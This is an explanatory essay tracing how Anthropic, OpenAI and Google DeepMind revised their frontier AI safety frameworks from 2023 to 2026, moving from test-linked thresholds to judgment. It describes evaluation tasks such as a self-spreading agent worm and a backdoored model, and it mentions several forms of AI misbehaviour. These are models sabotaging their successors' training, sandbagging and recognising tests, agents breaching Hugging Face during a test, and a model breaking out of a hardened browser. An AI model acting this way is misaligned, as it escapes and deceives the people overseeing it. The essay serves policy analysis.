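# Why frontier AI developers moved from fixed, test-linked capability thresholds to discretionary judgment

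## What a fixed, test-linked capability threshold is

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy for assessing and limiting the catastrophic risks of its own models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own by mid-2024. Each set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company would need stronger safeguards. A few of these thresholds were test-linked, meaning that a stated result on a named test counted as crossing them. By 2026 the largest developers relied much more on discretionary judgment, in which officials weigh several kinds of evidence rather than commit in advance to act on a single result. Anthropic had also dropped its first policy's commitment to pause. Observers disagree about the reasons for these changes.

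### Why companies wrote frameworks in 2023

In 2023, AI companies had to plan for models that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon or copy themselves across the internet. No model could yet do either, and nobody knew when one would. Anthropic (2026) later described its first policy as an attempt to deal with risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. Governments were also asking about these risks. The British government, which hosted an AI safety summit that November, had called for "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic welcomed the call in *Responsible Capability Scaling* and described its commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of its policy.

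Much of the design came from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argued that the idea should appeal to people who disagreed about how close catastrophe might be. Those who thought it might be close could expect the tests to halt development soon, while those who thought the worry premature could expect to run some tests and otherwise carry on. It added in parentheses that this depended on the evaluations being accurate enough. *RSPs are pauses done right* defended the approach, calling it "evaluation-gated scaling", and preferred it to vaguer calls for a general pause.

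Anthropic also wanted its policy to push its own staff to finish safeguards before a launch, to set an example that rivals would copy, and to serve as a template for later law. Rivals did copy it, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, of which nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development.

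### If-then commitments and their four links

The promise in these policies is called an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) and credited the term to another paper.

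His example was a model that could advise a malicious person on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He had in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise, and he suggested that a chance of success above 10 percent might count as substantial. A company could release such a model only in a form that reliably kept determined users from getting the advice. It would also have to keep the model's weights, its numerical parameters, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A company that could not do both should neither deploy nor store the model.

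An if-then commitment involves four steps. A company describes a capability in words, then picks a test to stand for it. Someone decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the company must apply particular safeguards or pause until they exist. A threshold is fixed and test-linked to the extent that the company has decided beforehand which test to use and which results would count as crossing the threshold.

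Developers can exercise discretion at every link. The capability description is often loose. OpenAI's first framework depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance", and Google's on whether it was "significantly enabling a non-expert". Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, pointed out that such wording leaves a lot of room in designing the harder tests.

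The tests that developers can choose from vary widely. One is an experiment in which amateurs, with and without the model, attempt a laboratory task that is as hard as making a weapon but uses a harmless substitute. Another is a set of biology questions that a model can answer in an afternoon. Testers also decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, and a model that fails with a plain prompt may succeed after extra training or with better tools. A model may also pass a test only because it has memorised similar problems.

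Someone has to judge whether a test result means what it appears to mean. The consequences of a result may be fixed in advance, as in OpenAI's first framework, which barred deployment of any model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards. Google's first framework set out capability levels and possible safeguards but left the company to match them case by case. Even where the match is fixed, officials must decide whether the safeguards work well enough. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats that as a separate threshold, which a model meets or fails after the company has applied its safeguards.

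### The autonomy threshold of September 2023

Anthropic's first policy contains the clearest example of a test-linked threshold. Anthropic (2023) sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A later model would reach ASL-3 if it either substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", which Anthropic defined as a "50% aggregate success rate" on tasks in an appendix.

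The capability behind the number was the ability to gather resources, find a way around computer systems, carry out a coherent plan and avoid shutdown. Anthropic did not propose to test that directly. It would test simpler precursors, each of which a competent human expert could finish in roughly two to eight hours. The appendix had five:

- building a counterfeit of Anthropic's own programming interface that collects users' access keys
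- writing a simple worm that spreads a language-model agent to almost undefended machines
- retraining an open model so that it insults anyone who asks its birthday and otherwise behaves normally
- exploiting a basic database vulnerability to get free access to a service
- adding an administration page to Flask, a common web programming tool

Each attempt had a budget of about $1,000, which Anthropic took to be roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time.

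A "50% aggregate success rate" meant that a model passed at least half the tasks, and it passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. With five tasks, a model could meet the threshold with only three successes in fifty attempts, provided each was on a different task. Twenty successes on the same two tasks would not be enough. Anthropic counted one success in ten as a pass because it thought developers could probably raise a 10 percent success rate much higher with little effort.

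Chance also affects the result, so even with an exact numerical threshold, the same model could cross it in one round of testing and fall short in another. If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 10 percent on every task has about a 77 percent chance of crossing the threshold in a given round, and a model with a true rate of 5 percent has about a 32 percent chance.

The numerical thresholds were more fixed than the tasks. Anthropic called the five tasks "placeholders" for the evaluation it would run if it had to run one that day, and expected them to change substantially. In October 2024 it reported that it had replaced them in its latest round of testing, and conceded that one could read the old policy as requiring a formal amendment first. The new tests may well be stronger, as Anthropic thought, but a company that can replace the tasks while keeping the 50 percent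 threshold has considerable control over the result.

The policy made Anthropic's response to a positive result partly automatic. If Anthropic already had the ASL-3 security measures, it would activate them before continuing to train. If it did not, it would pause training and investigate. The next step depended on a judgment about the test and the model. If the investigation found the test overly conservative and the model not close to dangerous, Anthropic would write new tests, amend the policy with its board's approval and resume training. If it found the model close to dangerous, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model was already past the danger point, the company would lock down the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them.

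The safeguards had to include security strong enough to make theft by non-state attackers unlikely. Anthropic could release a model only if world-class experts had tried to extract dangerous help from it and failed. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly toward catastrophe, Anthropic could envisage loosening the restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments.

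The other route to ASL-3, catastrophic misuse, had no numerical threshold. Anthropic planned to measure how much a model increased risk beyond what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, a comparison that later debates call uplift, but it had not yet settled on the tests. Even the first framework, then, relied only partly on fixed, test-linked thresholds. Among other developers, METR found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, whereas Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds to keep flexibility while the science was still developing.

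### Safety buffers

Anthropic meant its tests to trigger before a model became dangerous. Its first policy aimed for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute between the trigger and the level of real concern. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without improvements in technique. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from other sources.

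Suppose a model is just below the trigger at one test. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold, so it may be at almost four times the trigger. The danger level is six times the trigger, which leaves a further factor of 1.5 so that training can continue while staff run the evaluation.

A success rate on programming tasks is not measured in effective compute. Developers need a reliable forecast of how the relevant abilities grow with scale to know that a success rate of three tasks out of five is a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level. Anthropic admitted a year later that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It removed the figure from the revised policy.

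A buffer also changes what a positive result means. A model that crosses the line may be close to dangerous, but it is quite possibly still safe. METR worried from the start about tests that would "constantly sound false alarms". A company with a wide buffer will sometimes have good grounds for dismissing an alarm as false. It can also dismiss one on poor grounds, and an outsider who sees only the rule cannot tell which it has done.

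### A threshold that no single test can decide

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that February, has a very different threshold. It concerns the automation of research, starting with AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if it determined that a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a ...".

That wording contains a number, but there is no test to run. Someone must choose a measure of AI progress, estimate how fast it rose between 2018 and 2024, estimate how fast it would rise with the model in use, and decide how much of the difference the model caused. Benchmarks and staff surveys can inform those estimates but don't settle them. Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that it could not be highly specific in advance about which evaluations would determine whether models had passed its thresholds.

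Readers soon noticed that the sentence could mean doubling the pace of overall AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers, and the second need not produce the first. In April 2026 Anthropic said it meant the pace of progress. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, illustrates the difference. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double the rate brings two years' worth of growth, or roughly an 81-fold gain. The July text also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling, and it adds another way to cross the threshold, which is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

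By then, Anthropic had also had to consider whether a dramatic speedup from AI tools would count if other factors slowed research by as much, so that overall progress stayed level. It decided that this would not count, and remarked that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anyone with the model and the budget could have checked the 2023 threshold, but adding a page to a web tool is far easier than surviving on the internet against people trying to stop you. Anthropic itself concluded in 2024 that autonomy at the level it had first described did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. The 2026 threshold is much closer to the event people fear, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of whether it has happened.

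### Absent, present or undetermined

Most dangerous-capability tests are easier than the harmful tasks they stand in for, so failing one is stronger evidence than passing it. A model that cannot answer questions about biology cannot coach someone through making a biological weapon, which makes failure good evidence that the capability is absent. Passing shows only that the model has one of the abilities it would need. Karnofsky predicted in December 2024 that, as models improved, easy tests would stop providing either reassurance or clear signs of danger.

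He proposed that companies also define "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could in principle run within a year or so, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as building the weapon. If a model passed, some doubt would remain, because success in a controlled trial doesn't prove that the model could enable harm in the real world. But there would be no further practical test to run, so he argued that the company should then assume a strong possibility that the model had the capability, and act on that assumption.

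By February 2026, Anthropic was describing a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high.

When a test result is unclear, a company's response depends on where its framework puts the burden of proof. If safeguards apply unless the company can rule the capability out, an unclear result triggers them, which is called precautionary activation. If safeguards apply only once someone has shown that the capability is present, an unclear result does not trigger them. In its original proposal, METR leaned toward caution by asking companies to name the observations that would show that continuing to scale was, or "strongly might be", unsafe.

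### The question about the change

People have offered five explanations for the move toward judgment. The first is that the tests stopped giving clear results. The second is that the danger depends on what people could do without the model, which no test of the model alone can measure. The third is that automatic consequences corrupt the assessment, because everyone involved knows the burdens a positive result will bring. The fourth is commercial and competitive pressure, and the fifth is that developers want to avoid promises that a regulator or court might enforce.

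These explanations can all be true, but they apply to different changes. Inconclusive tests are a reason to let officials decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a company could do that and still promise to pause if they decided it had. Competition could explain why a company dropped the promise to pause, but it gives little reason to rewrite the definition of dangerous autonomy. It is therefore useful to ask how much each explanation contributed to each change at each company.

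## What changed in the companies' policies from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all revised their policies between 2023 and 2026. This section sorts the changes by the four links of an if-then commitment (description, test, decision and consequence) so that they can be matched to explanations. A revision loosens a link if it gives the company more room to choose or requires less of it, and tightens the link if it does the reverse. Some revisions at Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened and tightened links.

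### Anthropic's revisions of 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on October 15, 2024. The company had reviewed its compliance during the first year and found four lapses. Two concerned the placeholder tasks and the sixfold buffer. One round of testing had also finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic considered the added risk minimal in every case. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its compliance.

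Anthropic added flexibility mainly to the link between tests and capability thresholds. It doubled the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and dropped the figure for the buffer. It had also decided that the early autonomy described in 2023 did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, so reaching the policy's one numerical trigger no longer required them. Officials now had to judge from the evidence as a whole whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic also broadened the clause that let it relax its safeguards if rivals went ahead without equivalent ones.

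Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards that a later model would need. To prevent misuse, it would vet customers who needed looser restrictions, screen requests and answers in real time, review traffic afterwards, and respond quickly when someone found a way around the protections. For security, it listed seventeen kinds of controls, including requiring several people to approve access to the model's weights and using fake weights to bait intruders. The plans were far more specific than most of the policy, and Anthropic labelled them non-binding. In 2026 it used the same arrangement on a larger scale, putting general commitments in the policy and detailed goals outside it.

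Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, from March 31, 2025, made the policy more precise by splitting one threshold for AI research abilities into two. The first covered models that could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the second covered models that could dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling. The new version gave more detail on the safeguards each would require. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic promised to re-examine its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards.

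Six weeks later, on May 14, Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor. It changed no threshold, but it reduced the security required once a model crossed one.

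### Version 3.0 and the end of the implied pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on February 24, 2026, and was a comprehensive rewrite. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compare the new version with the earlier text point by point.

The largest change was that Anthropic dropped its implied unilateral commitment to pause whenever its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic had described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed this language, and Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that this was the biggest change. In version 3.1, on April 2, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought a pause appropriate, which is much weaker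 than a commitment to pause. Williams and Freund found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet the commitments that version 3.0 retains.

Those commitments are now separate from a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections in place for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. If a model could do serious damage by sabotage, Anthropic will describe the model's capabilities and how it monitors the model. The industry recommendations are more demanding. At certain thresholds, every developer should offer a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Developers should also have security that can stop a state from stealing a model's weights, which the research institute RAND calls Security Level 4. Anthropic promises to promote these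 recommendations but does not commit to following them alone, arguing that a company that slowed down by itself would fall behind less careful ones.

It did add a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards, if it has strong evidence that they work better and it can adopt them at similar cost.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities. Version 3.0 specifies them only for the next level, because Anthropic came to see longer-range requirements as "overly rigid", and it no longer mentions ASL-4. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, so outsiders would have struggled to check part of the commitment it dropped.

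The rewrite also dropped the lower of the two research thresholds that Anthropic had separated a year earlier. That threshold was the ability to do all the work of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them. Version 3.0 has only the higher threshold, the compression of two years of progress into one, and Anthropic is no longer committed to writing an affirmative case. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower threshold, but admitted that crossing it was getting harder to rule out with confidence.

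Anthropic described some risks in more detail and dropped others. It added high-stakes sabotage, in which a model with access to sensitive systems manipulates how its successors are trained or used, and it divided chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones. It removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with a passage on cyber operations, a risk it had been assessing without making it a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals and guessed that Anthropic had come to consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

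### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic replaced its old commitments with two new kinds of document. One, the Risk Report, is due every three to six months and covers all publicly deployed models, plus any internal models that Anthropic believes pose significant further risk. The company must assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk, meaning the danger its own models add to what already exists, and explain why it decided to proceed. If the decision rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the report. Outside review was required only when Anthropic heavily redacted a report on an extremely capable model.

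Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates how the company now reaches a decision. Its section on misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) builds an argument from eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Test results serve as evidence for particular claims, and no single score determines the conclusion. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. Readers can dispute any step of the argument, which they could not do with a bare verdict, but they have no rule for establishing that Anthropic reached the wrong answer.

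The second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls them ambitious but achievable and says they are not hard commitments, though it concedes that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. Some are quite exact. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters by January 1, 2027. The method had to find at least as much as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on October 6, 2026. The goal had a stated comparison and a deadline, which few of the capability thresholds ever had, but missing it would have caused Anthropic some embarrassment without delaying a model.

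The October edition of the Roadmap also adds a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Williams and Freund welcomed both documents but objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic partly met this objection in version 3.2, on April 29, which lets the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. In version 3.3, on May 26, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger it had in mind. It introduced the more detailed research threshold in version 3.4, on July 8, which was still the latest version when Anthropic updated its list on December 2, 2026.

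### OpenAI's move from four levels to two

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on December 18, 2023. Under it, OpenAI graded each model as Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category of risk, once before applying safeguards and once after. Whether OpenAI could deploy the model depended on the second grade.

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI replaced this scheme with one that keeps only two levels, High and Critical (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Before deploying a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs them during development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders can approve or reject the recommendations of an internal Safety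 Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee.

OpenAI's rules for what follows from a risk level changed more than the number of levels suggests. In 2023 OpenAI planned to rerun its tests with the safeguards switched on and see whether the grade fell. In 2025 its leaders had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the two texts, calls the old method totally inadequate. Safeguards usually work when a tester asks directly for something dangerous, but they can still fail against a user determined to get around them, so a model with weak protection could have earned a safe grade. The commentary also calls the new standard extremely vague, because OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that the safeguards will hold. Both criticisms seem right, though judging whether safeguards are good enough is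 still an improvement on the old rule, which was definite but measured the wrong thing.

The 2025 descriptions are fairly concrete in places. A model reaches High in AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help toward making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from shifting as newer models come into everyday use. The wording still leaves a good deal open, including whether the model would have to enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them, a question raised in the commentary.

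OpenAI also limited the risks it would track to those that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities qualified. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research subjects that also included long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). It removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address it through rules on how its models behave and how customers may use them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument for removing persuasion unconvincing.

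He also regretted the loss of the lower levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* acknowledges that Low and Medium had no practical effect, since every decent model was at least Medium and everyone agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models. But those levels gave outsiders a scale for discussing how close a model was to danger. With only High and Critical, a model that has almost reached High has the same official status as one that is nowhere near it.

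OpenAI loosened its promises about testing as well. In 2023 it promised to have independent third parties audit its results, and to test versions of its models specially trained for each kind of misuse. According to the critical commentary, OpenAI ignored both promises. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI uses outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants it, which the commentary considers weaker but more honest. The 2025 text is more demanding in other respects. OpenAI now writes a separate report on its safeguards, and it addresses the danger that a misaligned model might cause harm inside the company before release, whereas the 2023 framework covered misalignment in a single sentence. Like Anthropic, OpenAI gave itself an escape clause.

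### OpenAI's announced rewrite of August 2026

In May 2026, when it published a separate document about its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, agents running one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported this as a rewrite of a document that no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI's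 wording was milder, and it gave no date for the change and no new thresholds.

The 2025 framework gave little detail about what a Critical model would require beyond sufficient safeguards during development, so OpenAI had to work out the rest when it already had such a model. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. It also isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its automatic monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

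One of OpenAI's new rules is as automatic as any in the 2023 policies. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. But the rule applies to a particular run of a model, while the older commitments determined whether the company could build or release the model at all.

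OpenAI confirmed the Critical finding on September 1. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Neither criterion includes a score. OpenAI reached its verdict by combining public and private benchmarks with assessments by experts, who found that Astra could break out of a hardened browser and take control of the underlying computer. That evidence makes the conclusion easy to accept, but OpenAI still had to judge whether Astra's abilities matched a written description.

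OpenAI does not seem to have published a new framework by early December. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November 17, still uses the tracked categories and two levels of the April 2025 framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's findings that both models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that is High in self-improvement.

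### Google DeepMind's added levels

Google DeepMind mostly added to its framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) described the changes in the third version, released on September 22, 2025. The company added harmful manipulation to its main thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. A model would reach the new threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier.

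The company also extended the review it conducts when a model reaches a capability level. It already conducted a "safety case review", a detailed analysis showing how it has reduced the risks to a manageable level, before an external launch. It now applies the same review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, because such a model could do harm while working on its successors, before any customer sees it.

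Google DeepMind left plenty of room for judgment in the link between test results and decisions. Its early-warning tests feed into what Flynn and colleagues call holistic assessments. The company must end each assessment by explicitly deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but no test result determines its answer.

On April 17, 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains to spot less extreme risks sooner. These partly serve the purpose Mowshowitz had valued in OpenAI's Low and Medium levels, which is to mark progress toward danger before a model reaches the main threshold.

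### Which links moved

The table gives the direction of each revision. A dash means little or no change.

| Revision | Description | Test | Decision | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, Oct 2024 | Looser: early autonomy no longer triggers ASL-3 | Looser: longer interval, no buffer figure | Looser: no numerical trigger | Looser: wider escape clause |
| Anthropic 2.1, Mar 2025 | Tighter: research levels separated, state weapons programs added | – | – | Tighter: more detail on safeguards |
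| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | – | – | – | Looser: security need not stop as many insiders |
| Anthropic 3.0, Feb 2026 | Mixed: sabotage added, lower research threshold removed | – | Tighter: published reasoning, some board approval | Looser: no implied pause, fewer future safeguards |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, Apr to Jul 2026 | Tighter: clearer research threshold | – | Tighter: Trust can request outside review | – |
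| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Mixed: clearer criteria, persuasion removed | Looser: no promised audit | – | Mixed: vaguer standard, internal risks covered |
| OpenAI, Aug 2026 (practice only) | – | – | – | Tighter: monitoring, isolation |
| Google DeepMind 3, Sep 2025 | Tighter: manipulation added, definitions sharpened | – | Mixed: overall judgment, explicit conclusion | Tighter: review of large internal uses |
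| Google DeepMind 3.1, Apr 2026 | Tighter: lower levels added | – | – | – |

Anthropic dropped its numerical trigger sixteen months before it dropped the implied pause. In between, its officials judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, but the company was still supposed to stop if its safeguards were not ready. Because Anthropic made the two changes separately, an explanation of one may not explain the other.

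Anthropic and OpenAI mainly weakened the connection between a stated result and a stated response, even as descriptions of dangerous capabilities often became more detailed and companies published more of their reasoning. Google DeepMind had never made that connection firmly, so it had less of a commitment to weaken. This comparison covers only three companies. METR also counted Meta and xAI among the developers with capability thresholds in 2025.

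### Whether "retreat" is the right word

Version 3.0 was arguably not a retreat. The companies always said that they would revise their policies, and OpenAI called its first framework a "living document". Anthropic kept every existing protection, including the ASL-3 safeguards. It added the promise to match better safeguards elsewhere, and it began to explain its decisions in a form that, according to Williams and Freund, no other frontier developer used. The escape clause had always made the old commitment conditional in principle.

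The reply concerns safeguards that do not exist yet. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from a high level of future protection, which it could lower if competitors did not adopt similar measures. It now starts from a lower level and will go higher if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. For example, under the old policy, a model at the relevant threshold would have required security against theft by states, and Anthropic would have had to invoke the escape clause to go without it. Under the new policy, Anthropic can go without it by default. The two policies could lead to the same security, but the company no longer has to justify the weaker option as an exception.

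The right to revise may show that Anthropic broke no rule by changing its policy, but it does not settle this point, because a company can use such a right to promise more or less. "Retreat" is inaccurate for present safeguards but seems a fair description for promises about future ones.

The size of the retreat depends on how firm the original promise was. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. They reacted badly to the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably, and they preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a commitment it would not keep. Others insist that the commitment was stronger than Anthropic later suggested, and the prominence the company gave it in 2023 supports them. Williams and Freund also accept that something valuable was lost when the commitment was dropped, because a pause would have been a credible signal of serious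 danger. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would provoke the same reaction.

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic held models back. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation and devotes a section to the "voluntary actions" Anthropic has taken toward them.

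## The argument that tests could not settle whether a threshold was crossed

The first reason Anthropic gave for its February 2026 rewrite was that its tests could not settle whether some models had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic had hoped that thresholds would create agreement about risk. When a model crossed one, the company would apply the safeguards itself, then use its test results to persuade other developers and governments to act too. In practice, it found the preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but Anthropic thought the science of evaluation was too undeveloped to show whether they had passed it. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, but with such uncertain results it would struggle to convince other developers that their models were dangerous.

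Anthropic's example of this "zone of ambiguity" is biology, where a long laboratory trial was no more conclusive than the quick tests its models were already passing. The quick tests may have been well designed, but they became less useful as models improved and stopped failing them.

### How much a pass reveals

Under Bayes' rule, an evaluator updates the odds that a model is dangerous by multiplying the earlier odds by the rate at which dangerous models get the observed result, then dividing by the rate at which harmless models get it.

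Suppose that 99 percent of dangerous models and 80 percent of harmless ones pass a biology test. If evaluators had put the chance that a model is dangerous at 10 percent, a pass raises it only to about 12 percent, because it multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.20, or 0.05, which lowers the chance to about 0.6 percent. The test can therefore provide strong evidence that a model is harmless but only weak evidence that it is dangerous.

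If an earlier generation had taken the same test, when only 5 percent of harmless models could pass it, a pass would have multiplied the odds of danger by about 20 and raised the probability from 10 percent to 69 percent. The same questions stopped working as an alarm because harmless models improved enough at biology to answer them.

Biology tests draw on much of the same knowledge, which limits how much evidence more quick tests can add. A model that passes nine will probably pass the tenth whether or not it is dangerous. Passing all ten would multiply the odds that a model is dangerous by more than eight if tests with these pass rates were independent, but the overlap makes the real increase smaller. Few harmless models pass harder tests, so a pass is alarming, but a dangerous model may fail them too, so a failure is less reassuring. A fixed threshold works well only with a test that nearly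 all dangerous models pass and nearly all harmless models fail.

Even the 99 percent figure may be too high. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique by Collman, Rogero and Brewer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Users may later find ways to get more out of it, and a sufficiently capable model may deliberately underperform. If one dangerous model in ten failed the test, and 80 percent of harmless ones still passed, a failure would only halve the odds that a model was dangerous. A failure would then give the company much less reassurance, and a pass would still give it little reason for alarm.

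### What went wrong in the first year

Anthropic's October 2024 review showed that it had run into these difficulties well before 2026. Some of the lapses concerned elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the missing techniques had led it to underestimate its models badly, and it began to track such gaps systematically. The round of testing that finished three days late did so because staff were improving their elicitation, so in that case the fixed timetable conflicted with getting better evidence.

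The sixfold safety buffer was a harder problem. Anthropic relied on observation and rough forecasts instead of confident predictions. It considered this acceptable while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

The review is good evidence that Anthropic did not invent the measurement problem to justify its 2026 rewrite. But only part of the problem was scientific, since Anthropic could have used the missing elicitation techniques, which were already standard practice. No one could forecast how close a model was to dangerous autonomy, but uncertainty about the size of a buffer was as good a reason to widen the buffer as to remove the figure.

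### Why research ability became harder to measure

Anthropic also found its threshold for AI research hard to judge. In February 2026 it said that ruling out that a model had crossed the lower research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Outside evaluators have had similar trouble.

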